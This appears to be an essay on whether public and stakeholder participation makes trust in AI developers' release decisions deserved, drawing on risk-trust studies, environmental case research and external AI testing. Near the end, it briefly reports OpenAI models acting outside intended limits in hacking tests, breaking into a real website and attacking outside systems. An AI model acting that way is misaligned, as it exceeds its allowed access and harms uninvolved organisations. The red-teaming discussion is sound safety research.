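Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, asked 103 students how strongly each of 45 hypothetical events at a nuclear plant would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, on a scale from 1 (very small effect) to 7 (very powerful effect). The only trust-raising event with a substantial effect was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant if they thought it unsafe. Of the students, 38.4% gave it the top rating.

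The strength of this evidence for decision control depends on how the ratings are summarized. Slovic reported only the share of students who gave each event a 7. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) compared the average ratings in his data. The board that could close the plant still ranked first of the 26 trust-raising events, but a local advisory board without that power ranked third, ahead of careful staff training and an on-site government inspector. Regular public hearings ranked only eighteenth. Much of the first board's appeal may therefore have come from local people constantly watching the managers.

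A high rating is also ambiguous. A student who gave the board a 7 might have expected to trust the plant's managers more, or just to feel safer without trusting them, since neighbours who can close a plant have less need to trust its managers.

The sample was a small group of students, who may not react as people living near a reactor would. They were also predicting how they would feel about hypothetical events, and none had seen a board use its power or fail to use it when it should have.

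### How easily trust is lost

Slovic drew a broader conclusion from the same ratings, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In Eiser and White's reanalysis, trust-lowering events had an average effect of 4.73 points, compared with 3.07 for trust-raising events. Slovic's explanation was that bad events, such as accidents and lies, are usually specific and easy to notice, while good ones are vague. For example, it is hard to say how many good events one day of safe operation contains.

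Part of the gap could reflect the events he chose, because the bad ones included drunken employees and falsified records, while the good ones included gifts to local charities. Later researchers found that the gap also depends on the type of news and what people already believe.

*Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared how single events and policies, which cover many events, affect trust. On a scale from −3 to +3, good policies raised trust in nuclear managers by 1.69 points and bad policies lowered it by 1.68, while good events raised it by 0.83 and bad events lowered it by 1.55. If AI is similar, a standing rule that lets a panel delay any release should build more trust than a single well-run workshop.

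For the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively than nuclear power, good news had a larger effect than bad news. The public may see AI developers more like nuclear companies than like drug companies, at least in Australia, where JWS Research found that far more people saw AI as a risk than as an opportunity.

People also interpret news to fit their existing views. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with clear opinions for or against it read events in line with those opinions, while undecided people still reacted more to bad news than to good. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) reported two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. After hearing good news, people who had already distrusted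 an industry trusted it less than other people did.

Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and questioned them again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones. The study measured attitudes to a technology rather than trust in its managers, but it is a reason to doubt that a single mistake always destroys trust.

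A developer that many people already distrust may gain little from even a good consultation. Undecided people are easier to sway, but a bad consultation would probably affect them more than a good one would.

### What happened in 239 environmental decisions

The largest study of real participation is Beierle and Cayford's *Democracy in Practice* (2002). They analysed 239 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions, from hearings on water quality to mediation over hazardous waste. They and their fellow coders read each case study and scored it low, medium or high on five goals, including building trust in the agency in charge.

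*Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001) reports trust scores for the same cases, though only 86 had good enough evidence to be scored. Of these, 45% scored high and 41% low, the worst result for any of the goals. Of the cases with evidence on educating participants, 77% scored high. It seems people can learn a lot from taking part without coming to trust the organisers.

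Cases scored high on trust more often when a small group tried to reach agreement than when an agency gathered opinions, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). In about half of the 239 cases, a small group sought agreement through negotiation, mediation or a consensus-seeking committee. In the rest, an agency used hearings, workshops or similar methods to gather opinions and usually kept the decision to itself.

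The difference was larger for an overall measure of success. More than 90% of negotiations and mediations were rated highly successful, compared with less than a quarter of public meetings and hearings, according to *The Effects of Public Participation*, part of a 2008 review by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body. *Democracy in Practice* also names the participants' motivation and the agency's responsiveness as key factors. Both findings concern success in general, so they do not show which features raised trust.

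Groups reach agreement more easily when they leave out the people who would disagree. Of the 73 cases in which a group seeking agreement resolved a conflict, 36% relied partly on leaving out certain people or issues. Fewer than half of all the cases with relevant evidence included any effort to consult the wider public, so little of the new trust spread beyond the participants.

Stakeholders can reach an agreement that people outside the group then oppose. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency brought businesses, environmentalists and public-interest groups together to negotiate rules on cleaner petrol. These old adversaries found creative compromises, but nobody had consulted the drivers who would pay for them. At a hearing in Milwaukee, angry motorists treated the rules as the result of "a rigged inside game". Near Rochester, New York, 11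 stakeholders chosen by a state agency agreed on a plan to control deer. Opponents won a court order that delayed it, and someone left fake pipe bombs at two households that supported it.

If a developer negotiates its release rules with a few safety organisations, those organisations might come to trust it more, while users who lose access to a popular feature might trust it less because they had no say in the rules.

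The 239 cases are weaker evidence than they may seem. The scores depend on what the original writers chose to report. The sample leaned towards successes, though Beierle and Cayford concluded that this had not changed their main findings. Agencies may also have chosen to negotiate where relations were already better.

People who report more trust in a survey will not necessarily behave accordingly. Researchers compared 20 American estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with 10 outside it. According to the National Academies, stakeholders in the programme reported more trust and fairness but did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The programme may have taken on harder problems, or its progress may have been only symbolic.

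### When having a say makes things worse

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues described the frustration effect, in which people who have had a say are less satisfied than people who have had none. People who were not consulted can blame a bad decision on the decision-makers' ignorance, but people who explained the problem clearly and got the same decision may conclude that those in charge understood and did not care.

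In one of Folger's studies, the effect appeared when people had a say, received a poor outcome, and then learned that others also thought it was unfair. It also seems more likely if bad outcomes continue, or if people suspect that the decision-maker had something to gain and invited comments only for show.

Letting people express their views can help even when it is too late to change anything. It did in the 1990 goal-setting experiment, but the students there had little at stake. The Belgian mini-public study is closer to a public dispute, and it found that ignoring people's recommendations left support lower than not consulting them at all. The interviews in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues may also have made losing a vote harder to accept.

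AI developers are badly placed to avoid the frustration effect. They make money from releases, which gives users a reason to doubt their motives. Users can also easily find others online who made the same complaint without result. If a developer consults people before every release but never changes its plans, each consultation gives them more evidence that their comments don't count.

A developer could delay this reaction by hiding how little the comments mattered. Its reputation might improve for a while, but people could accuse it of participation-washing.

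### Participation-washing and the case for modest consultation

Mona Sloane and colleagues accused machine-learning projects of participation-washing in 2020. They distinguished participation as work, such as labelling data or correcting a system's mistakes, from participation as consultation and as justice. Participation as justice involves lasting relationships and a real share of power. Users who correct a chatbot's errors do useful work for its developer, often without pay or credit. A developer that described those corrections as democratic control over its model would be participation-washing.

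Writing as head of inclusive research at Partnership on AI, Park (2025) makes a similar criticism from inside the field in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*. She warns that participants may feel they have wasted their time if nobody uses their input, and that engagement can give harmful technology "a veneer of social good". Governments can have this problem too. Lerman (2026), in *Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance*, fears that new projects in which American governments share decisions with communities could produce "largely symbolic interactions" without real reform.

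Defenders of modest consultation can reply that it often improves decisions even when participants have no power, as it did when Denver's residents talked planners out of the shopping lessons. In Beierle and Cayford's study, 68% of the cases with evidence on decision quality scored high on it, but these include negotiations as well as consultations.

Even a short discussion can help. In an experiment described by the National Academies, some people said in a survey how much they would pay to plant trees, while others did so after a small-group discussion. The discussion participants considered more issues, and their existing attitudes influenced their answers less, but the average amount they offered did not change.

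The public may value consultation too. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents considered it one of the most important preconditions for trusting the regulation of genetically modified food. The others were labels that let people avoid the product, a test to detect modified ingredients, and making companies pay for any damage, so respondents wanted more than consultation.

Both sides have a point, because the critics mostly object to what an organisation claims about a consultation. Suppose 200 users find a way to make a model reveal private data. Fixing the fault is worthwhile even if the users had no say over the model's release. The developer could honestly report that users had found the fault, but not that they had approved the model.

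Critics might still object that honest small improvements can make a harmful project respectable. Park argues that participation cannot repair a product that is harmful by design. If a developer asks only how to release a model, and never whether to release it, people with that objection have no way to raise it.

### Seven conditions for raising trust

The evidence on specific conditions is thin. *Valuing Administrative Democracy* (Feinstein and Walters, 2026) observes that supporters and critics of public participation in government both rely on assumptions about how much people value it. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) reports that most studies that use trust to explain how people view hazards are surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect. Settles, in a research poster on German democracy, finds that researchers have done little systematic study of when participation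 builds trust.

Real projects also make it hard to study one condition at a time. The National Academies' *Practice*, another chapter of the 2008 review, distinguishes between how many kinds of people take part, how early they join, how much time they spend and how much influence they have. Organisers who offer more of one usually offer more of the others, so researchers cannot easily tell which one affected the outcome.

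**Influence** is one of the best-supported conditions. Besides Slovic's ratings, the evidence includes an experiment in which Joseph Arvai surveyed 378 people about NASA's plan to use a nuclear generator in space. Everyone read the same information about its risks and benefits. Some also read that experts had planned the mission, while others read that public participation and expert knowledge had counted equally. According to the National Academies, those who read about public participation were more supportive of the decision and the process, although both groups ranked the risks similarly.

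Arvai measured support rather than trust, but his participants, like most of a developer's users, had only heard about the public's role. They could not check what they heard, so a false claim of public influence might have raised support just as much, at least until someone exposed it.

**Early participation** improved perceived fairness in the 1990 experiment, and the *Practice* chapter recommends letting people help define the problem and design the process. For an AI model, people would need to join before the developer decides which test results would stop a release. By launch week, changing the plan would be expensive, so managers would have a strong reason to explain objections away.

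*Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) is among the few studies that tested **access to information** and measured trust. In its experimental survey of 393 student nurses, open communication about workplace risks raised trust in the people who managed them, but a lack of communication lowered it by more. Bad news then reduced trust among nurses who already had little, while good news raised it only among those who already had a lot.

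A developer that is open from the start may therefore lose less trust when something goes wrong, although the experiments with algorithms leave it unclear which kinds of information help.

The closest evidence on whether **a reasoned response** raises trust is that responsive agencies had more success in Beierle and Cayford's cases. But an agency can respond by changing its plan or by explaining why it won't, and the finding doesn't show whether an explanation alone is enough. A good explanation might reassure people that someone considered their idea, while a weak one would give them something new to object to. A developer could test this by choosing at random which rejected suggestions get a full explanation, then asking everyone how much they trust the decision.

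The evidence on **independence** is also indirect. Wastchak analysed 239 participation case studies in a dissertation and found that projects had more success with an outside facilitator than with one from the agency's staff. Outsiders may have run better meetings, or agencies that were more committed to the process may have been more willing to hire them. In *Rebuilding Social Trust in the Management of Radioactive Waste*, Kasperson (2011) told Congress that nuclear waste programmes needed truly independent reviewers, including "knowledgeable, demanding critics". Inviting critics is a more convincing signal than inviting friends, but Kasperson was giving expert advice rather than reporting a measurement.

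Results on **fair selection** are mixed. The National Academies describe a study of citizens' boards that advised on cleaning up American nuclear sites. The two boards with the most diverse views did best, but three that lacked important groups did slightly better than three with a moderate range of views. In a review of research on the US Forest Service, ten studies named broad participation as a key to success and six suggested the opposite.

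This may be because a wider group has more to disagree about, which makes the process less pleasant for its members. A narrow group disadvantages people outside it, as the petrol and deer cases show, but researchers seldom survey those people. How participants are selected may therefore matter more to the wider public's trust than these studies suggest.

Nobody appears to have tested whether **protection from retaliation** makes participation raise trust. Slovic's students ranked rewarding employees for finding problems fifth of the 26 trust-raising events, which suggests that outsiders care how a company treats staff who report bad news. Protection also matters because a panel cannot take employees' silence as a sign that they have no concerns if they fear for their jobs. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals led some staff to say they had this fear.

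The grades below rate the evidence that each condition affects trust. "Moderate" means that a study measured trust or something close to it, such as support, and that most related evidence agrees. "Limited" means that an experiment found an effect on perceived fairness. "Weak" means that the evidence consists of correlations, expert advice or reasoning. No condition is graded higher than "moderate", because no study has tested how any of them affects trust in an AI developer's release decisions.

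| Condition | Closest evidence | What it measured | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Slovic; Arvai's experiment | Predicted trust; support for a decision | Moderate |
| Early timing | The 1990 goal-setting experiment | Perceived fairness | Limited |
| Access to information | Conchie and Burns | Trust in risk management | Moderate |
| A reasoned response | Beierle and Cayford | Overall success | Weak |
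| Independence | Wastchak | Overall success | Weak |
| Fair selection | Studies of cleanup boards and the Forest Service | Overall success, with mixed results | Weak |
| Protection from retaliation | Slovic, on rewards for employees | Predicted trust | Weak |

### Two reviews of the same model

Suppose two developers, A and B, build equally capable models. In testing, each finds that beginners using its model can break into 9 of 20 practice websites. Each adds the same safeguard, which cuts the number to 4, and they release their models on the same day. The products are equally safe, but the developers involve stakeholders in their safety decisions very differently.

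Developer A starts 12 weeks before the planned release. An outside organisation draws 24 users by lot, and staff elect six colleagues to join them. The panel agrees with the developer that beginners must not be able to break into more than five of the websites. An evaluator that the developer did not choose runs the tests and gives the panel all the results. Staff have written permission to speak to the panel in private. The panel can delay the release by up to six weeks if two-thirds of its members agree.

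When the panel sees the figure of nine, it votes for a four-week delay so that the developer can add the safeguard. It also makes three suggestions. The developer adopts two and rejects the third, which was to release full records of the successful attacks. It publishes its reason, which is that criminals could copy the attacks.

Five days before launch, with the date already announced, Developer B invites 30 of its most enthusiastic users to a video call. Its engineers have quietly added the safeguard, and managers show the users a one-page summary that mentions neither the nine websites nor the repair. Nineteen users ask for stronger protection against hacking. Developer B never replies to them, and its launch announcement describes the model as "shaped by our community". A manager warns an engineer not to discuss the tests with anyone outside the company.

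On launch day, the second developer may well be more trusted than the first. Its model is on time, and most users cannot tell its "community" from a panel with a vote. Some of its 30 guests probably feel honoured. The first developer has annoyed people who were waiting for its model, and its managers may have shocked some panel members with how much risk they were willing to accept.

The comparison changes if a journalist learns about the nine websites. Users of A's model can read that a panel saw the figure and delayed the release because of it. Users of B's model learn that the company hid the figure from the people it claimed to have listened to. The 19 users who asked for better protection discover that they were the majority and that nobody answered them, which is close to the situation in which Folger found the frustration effect. In Slovic's list, a cover-up was the fourth most damaging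 of the 19 trust-lowering events.

White and Eiser's figures for nuclear managers give a rough idea of B's gamble. Suppose that the video call raises trust by 0.83 points, like their average good event, but that trust falls by 1.55 points if the truth comes out, like their average bad event. If p is the chance of exposure, B gains on average only when:

0.83 × (1 − p) > 1.55 × p

This holds when p is below about 35%. The real threshold is probably lower, since a cover-up does more damage than the average bad event. A's standing panel is closer to a good policy, which raised trust by 1.69 points, and it has no secret for a journalist to expose. But that figure also applies only if people notice the policy, and A would have to keep to it at the next release, when the delay might be far longer than four weeks.

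## When is the added trust deserved?

Participation can persuade people to trust a developer that doesn't deserve it. On launch day, people might well have trusted Developer B more than Developer A, even though B had hidden its worst test result. B's video call would count as a success if trust were the only goal, but people who rely on a developer also need it to deserve their trust.

### Well-placed trust

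In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust is valuable to the people who give it only if they place it well. Misplaced trust mostly benefits people who deceive others, such as the fraudster Bernard Madoff, to whom supposedly shrewd professionals had entrusted billions. People can also misplace mistrust, as parents did when they refused the MMR vaccine and left their children at risk of measles. In another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said she would aim for more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy.

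Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust by asking them, but learning who deserves that trust is much harder because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are like. O'Neill therefore asked two questions about any system for holding people to account. Does it give them a reason to behave better, and does it help everyone else decide whether to trust them?

The answers can differ, as they probably did when METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring and the public saw only a summary of the review. Publishing more doesn't always help. O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms, which can be so complex that patients sign them without understanding them. A safety report that only specialists can follow has the same weakness.

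She also called the empirical study of trust "largely a distraction". That goes too far, because we can't tell whether people are misplacing their trust without measuring it. But it is a fair warning about the experiments in earlier sections. Fulay and colleagues found a real increase in trust, but their participants were mistaken to trust votes that had played no part in the outcome.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted if it depends on trustworthiness, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust. The definition concerns AI models, but it works for companies too. If Developer B's engineers had never added the safeguard, the guests on the video call would have heard the same presentation and trusted B just as much, so their trust was unwarranted even though the model turned out to be as safe as A's. If Developer A had left out the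 safeguard, its panel would have seen that beginners could still break into nine of the websites.

### How much should an offer of participation change your mind?

An example with invented numbers shows how much trust different kinds of participation deserve. Suppose there are 200 developers, 100 careful and 100 careless, and you can't tell which are which. From your point of view, each developer has a 50% chance of being careful.

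Each developer can let outside evaluators test its models and publish the results. Of the careful developers, 80% accept. Only 20% of the careless ones do, because the rest fear what the tests would show. That makes 100 developers that accept, 80 of them careful, so learning that a developer has accepted should raise your belief from 50% to 80%. As a formula:

P(careful | accepts) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

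Suppose that 80 of 100 careful developers and 70 of 100 careless ones hold a consultation that gives participants no power. Of the 150 developers that consult, 80 are careful, so a consultation should raise your confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to only about 53%. If your confidence rises to 80% instead, about 27 of the 30 added percentage points are undeserved.

Stakeholders can also learn from a refusal. A developer that turns down the testing has only a 20% chance of being careful, compared with 40% for one that skips the consultation.

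Anything that makes testing safer for careless developers also makes it a weaker signal:

| What the developer does | Careful developers that do it | Careless developers that do it | Your belief should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts testing by evaluators it did not choose, who publish the results | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Accepts testing, but chooses the testers | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Accepts testing, but may withhold the results | 80% | 65% | 55% |
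| Holds a consultation without power | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Accepts testing because the law requires it | 100% | 100% | 50% |

These figures cover only the decision to accept. Published test results would move your belief further, even where the law requires the tests. A careful developer may build a dangerous model by mistake, so being 80% sure that a developer is careful does not mean you should be 80% sure that its model is safe.

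Real contracts have included some of the terms that weaken the inference. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and the terms of the agreements were confidential, so a tester could have had trouble telling readers what conditions it had worked under. However, OpenAI said it never made payment depend on the results, which removes one reason for testers to be lenient.

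In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want each audit to carry one of four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the facts behind them changed, for example after an important update to the model.

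Labels like these would help readers decide how much to adjust their beliefs, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the co-authors work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in expanding the field.

### Does taking part improve the decision?

Participation can also make trust more deserved by making the developer's decisions better. Participants may know something the developer doesn't, or notice its mistakes.

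The best-documented example is the review of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and retrain. OpenAI first tried to make the model as dangerous as possible through further training, to estimate how much a malicious user could achieve in biology and hacking. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed this method. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

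METR (2025) describes some of these changes. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. A good score on ProtocolQA could therefore have pushed a new model into OpenAI's "High" risk category, and METR asked for extra checks on the test. OpenAI replaced a version of the test that had overestimated models' performance, retested the models, and added training examples of procedures with deliberate errors.

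The outsiders improved the testing. The corrected test would have made models look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than the old one did, so their advice didn't simply make OpenAI more cautious.

It is less clear that METR's recommendations improved the decision. OpenAI limited them to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. When METR asked what results would put a model in the "High" category, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not reveal them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether better measurements could have changed the outcome. OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to 8.

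Other evidence comes from red-teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found it unintentionally imitating a user's voice. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on its image generator, says outside groups helped find gaps in the company's own evaluations. But both companies chose which successes to mention.

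*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) is more independent. In every case it studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. This supports red-teaming rather than participation, because a developer's staff can red-team too. The argument for including outsiders is that staff have conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release. Staff may also look only for the kinds of harm the developer has already listed, a concern that led to the public exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). A nurse or a farmer might ask a model questions that an engineer wouldn't think of.

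Finding a fault doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Brundage and colleagues credit British and American government testers with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Yet Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though testers from the same two governments had bypassed its safeguards. Red-teaming has also missed various faults in general-purpose models, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

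None of these sources compares a developer's decisions with and without outsiders. A partial test would be to plant 20 known faults in a model, then give a team of staff and a mixed team of staff and outsiders the same number of hours to find them. If the mixed team found more, the developer would have a reason to invite outsiders even if nobody trusted it more as a result.

### Objections to wider participation

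In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues against the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, because broad participation is expensive, overlaps with existing government, and itself leads people to overlook moral problems. He is objecting to participation by the general public, and most such objections apply less to staff or regulators. The ratings below are judgements based on what each group knows and can do.

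| Objection | Staff | The public | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Weak for technical staff | Strong for designing tests, weaker for setting acceptable risk | Weak if they can hire specialists |
| Confidentiality and security | Weak, since many already have access | Strong for unreleased models | Moderate, depending on their own security |
| Delay | Weak if they join in from the start | Strong near a launch | Moderate, since the law can set deadlines |
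| Unrepresentative participants | Strong if they claim to speak for users | Strong for volunteers, weaker for people chosen by lot | Weak at home, stronger for users abroad |
| Lending legitimacy to concentrated power | Moderate, since managers can point to internal debate | Strong if the public cannot refuse | Strong if the industry has captured them |

Most people lack the expertise to design a test for biological risks, and bad advice could make a decision worse. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, argues that residents should decide the goals, limits and acceptable risks, while experts work out the technical details. A developer could similarly let a panel decide how much help a model may give inexperienced hackers, and have engineers measure how much it actually gives.

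This is a good reply, but the two jobs overlap. A panel can't judge whether a score of 5 out of 20 is acceptable unless someone explains what it means for real websites, and whoever explains it can influence the panel's judgment. The panel would therefore need advisers who don't work for the developer.

Each new person with access to an unreleased model could leak information or lose control of a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted outside the intended limits during hacking tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute and a private company, Irregular. A setup mistake in Irregular's testing let a model reach the internet and break into a real website. But OpenAI's own testing led to a much larger attack on Hugging Face, so keeping tests inside the company is not obviously safer.

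Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. This would work for professional evaluators and officials but not for a thousand volunteers. The volunteers would have to contribute in ways that don't require access to secrets, such as debating acceptable risks.

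Participation takes time and money. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, describes a crisis-reporting system in Malawi that community councils oversee. Travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget. The author still considers the expense worthwhile because people may reject a system they had no part in governing. The author also recommends separating real emergencies from decisions that only seem urgent to engineers.

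*The urban right to AI* adds that developers should compare the expense and delay of participation with the harm a release could cause, and spend more on participation when the risk is greater. Developers can avoid much of the delay if participants agree on the limits before training ends. But some decisions can't wait. If criminals are already exploiting a fault in a released model, the developer should repair it first and consult people afterwards.

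The people who take part often aren't typical of those a decision affects. The *International Scientific Report* warns that red-teamers don't always represent the public, so they may overlook some harms. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, agree with Himmelreich that involving everyone is neither feasible nor desirable, and propose representative groups instead.

Even a fair lottery can leave out a minority by chance. If a group makes up 5% of users, a panel of 24 has about a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of including none of its members, so organisers may need to reserve places. How much this matters depends on the task. One tester with unusual skills may find more faults than ten typical users, but a panel that decides which risks are acceptable should include the people most likely to suffer from them.

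One worry is that participation lends legitimacy to concentrated power, a problem known as participation-washing. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) analyses official documents from three American public programmes, including a tool for screening families and a police surveillance scheme. It argues that institutions turned residents' views into meeting counts, coded feedback and compliance reports, which they could process without giving up any authority. Residents partly escaped this only in Oakland. Official documents are better evidence of how institutions recorded participation than of how much influence people had, but the analysis is still relevant to developers because they also publish figures on how many people they have consulted.

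Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that participants need real power, including the option to refuse a system altogether, backed by regulation and outside audits. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For AI, this would presumably mean a regulator that answers to the public rather than a citizens' panel at every company.

They disagree partly about whether AI needs public approval. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, Himmelreich believes that the heavy burdens of participation would be justified if AI itself coerced people or had pervasive effects on their lives, but he denies that it does. They respond that people can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance or the courts. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) likewise reject eight common arguments against democratising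 AI, though they accept that doing so may have drawbacks.

The point about opting out is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, which people can choose not to use, but strong for decisions about dangerous models. Nobody at Hugging Face or Australia's Medicare agreed to let OpenAI's agents into their systems, and refusing to use ChatGPT would not have avoided the risk. Himmelreich's objection that participation duplicates existing government is weaker in Britain and the United States, where the bodies that test models cannot block a release.

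His alternative still has a practical advantage. A regulator could have technical staff, secure access and legal powers that a citizens' panel lacks, and it would not need an invitation from the developer. The two approaches can be combined. A panel chosen by lot could advise on how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator could write that limit into law and enforce it.
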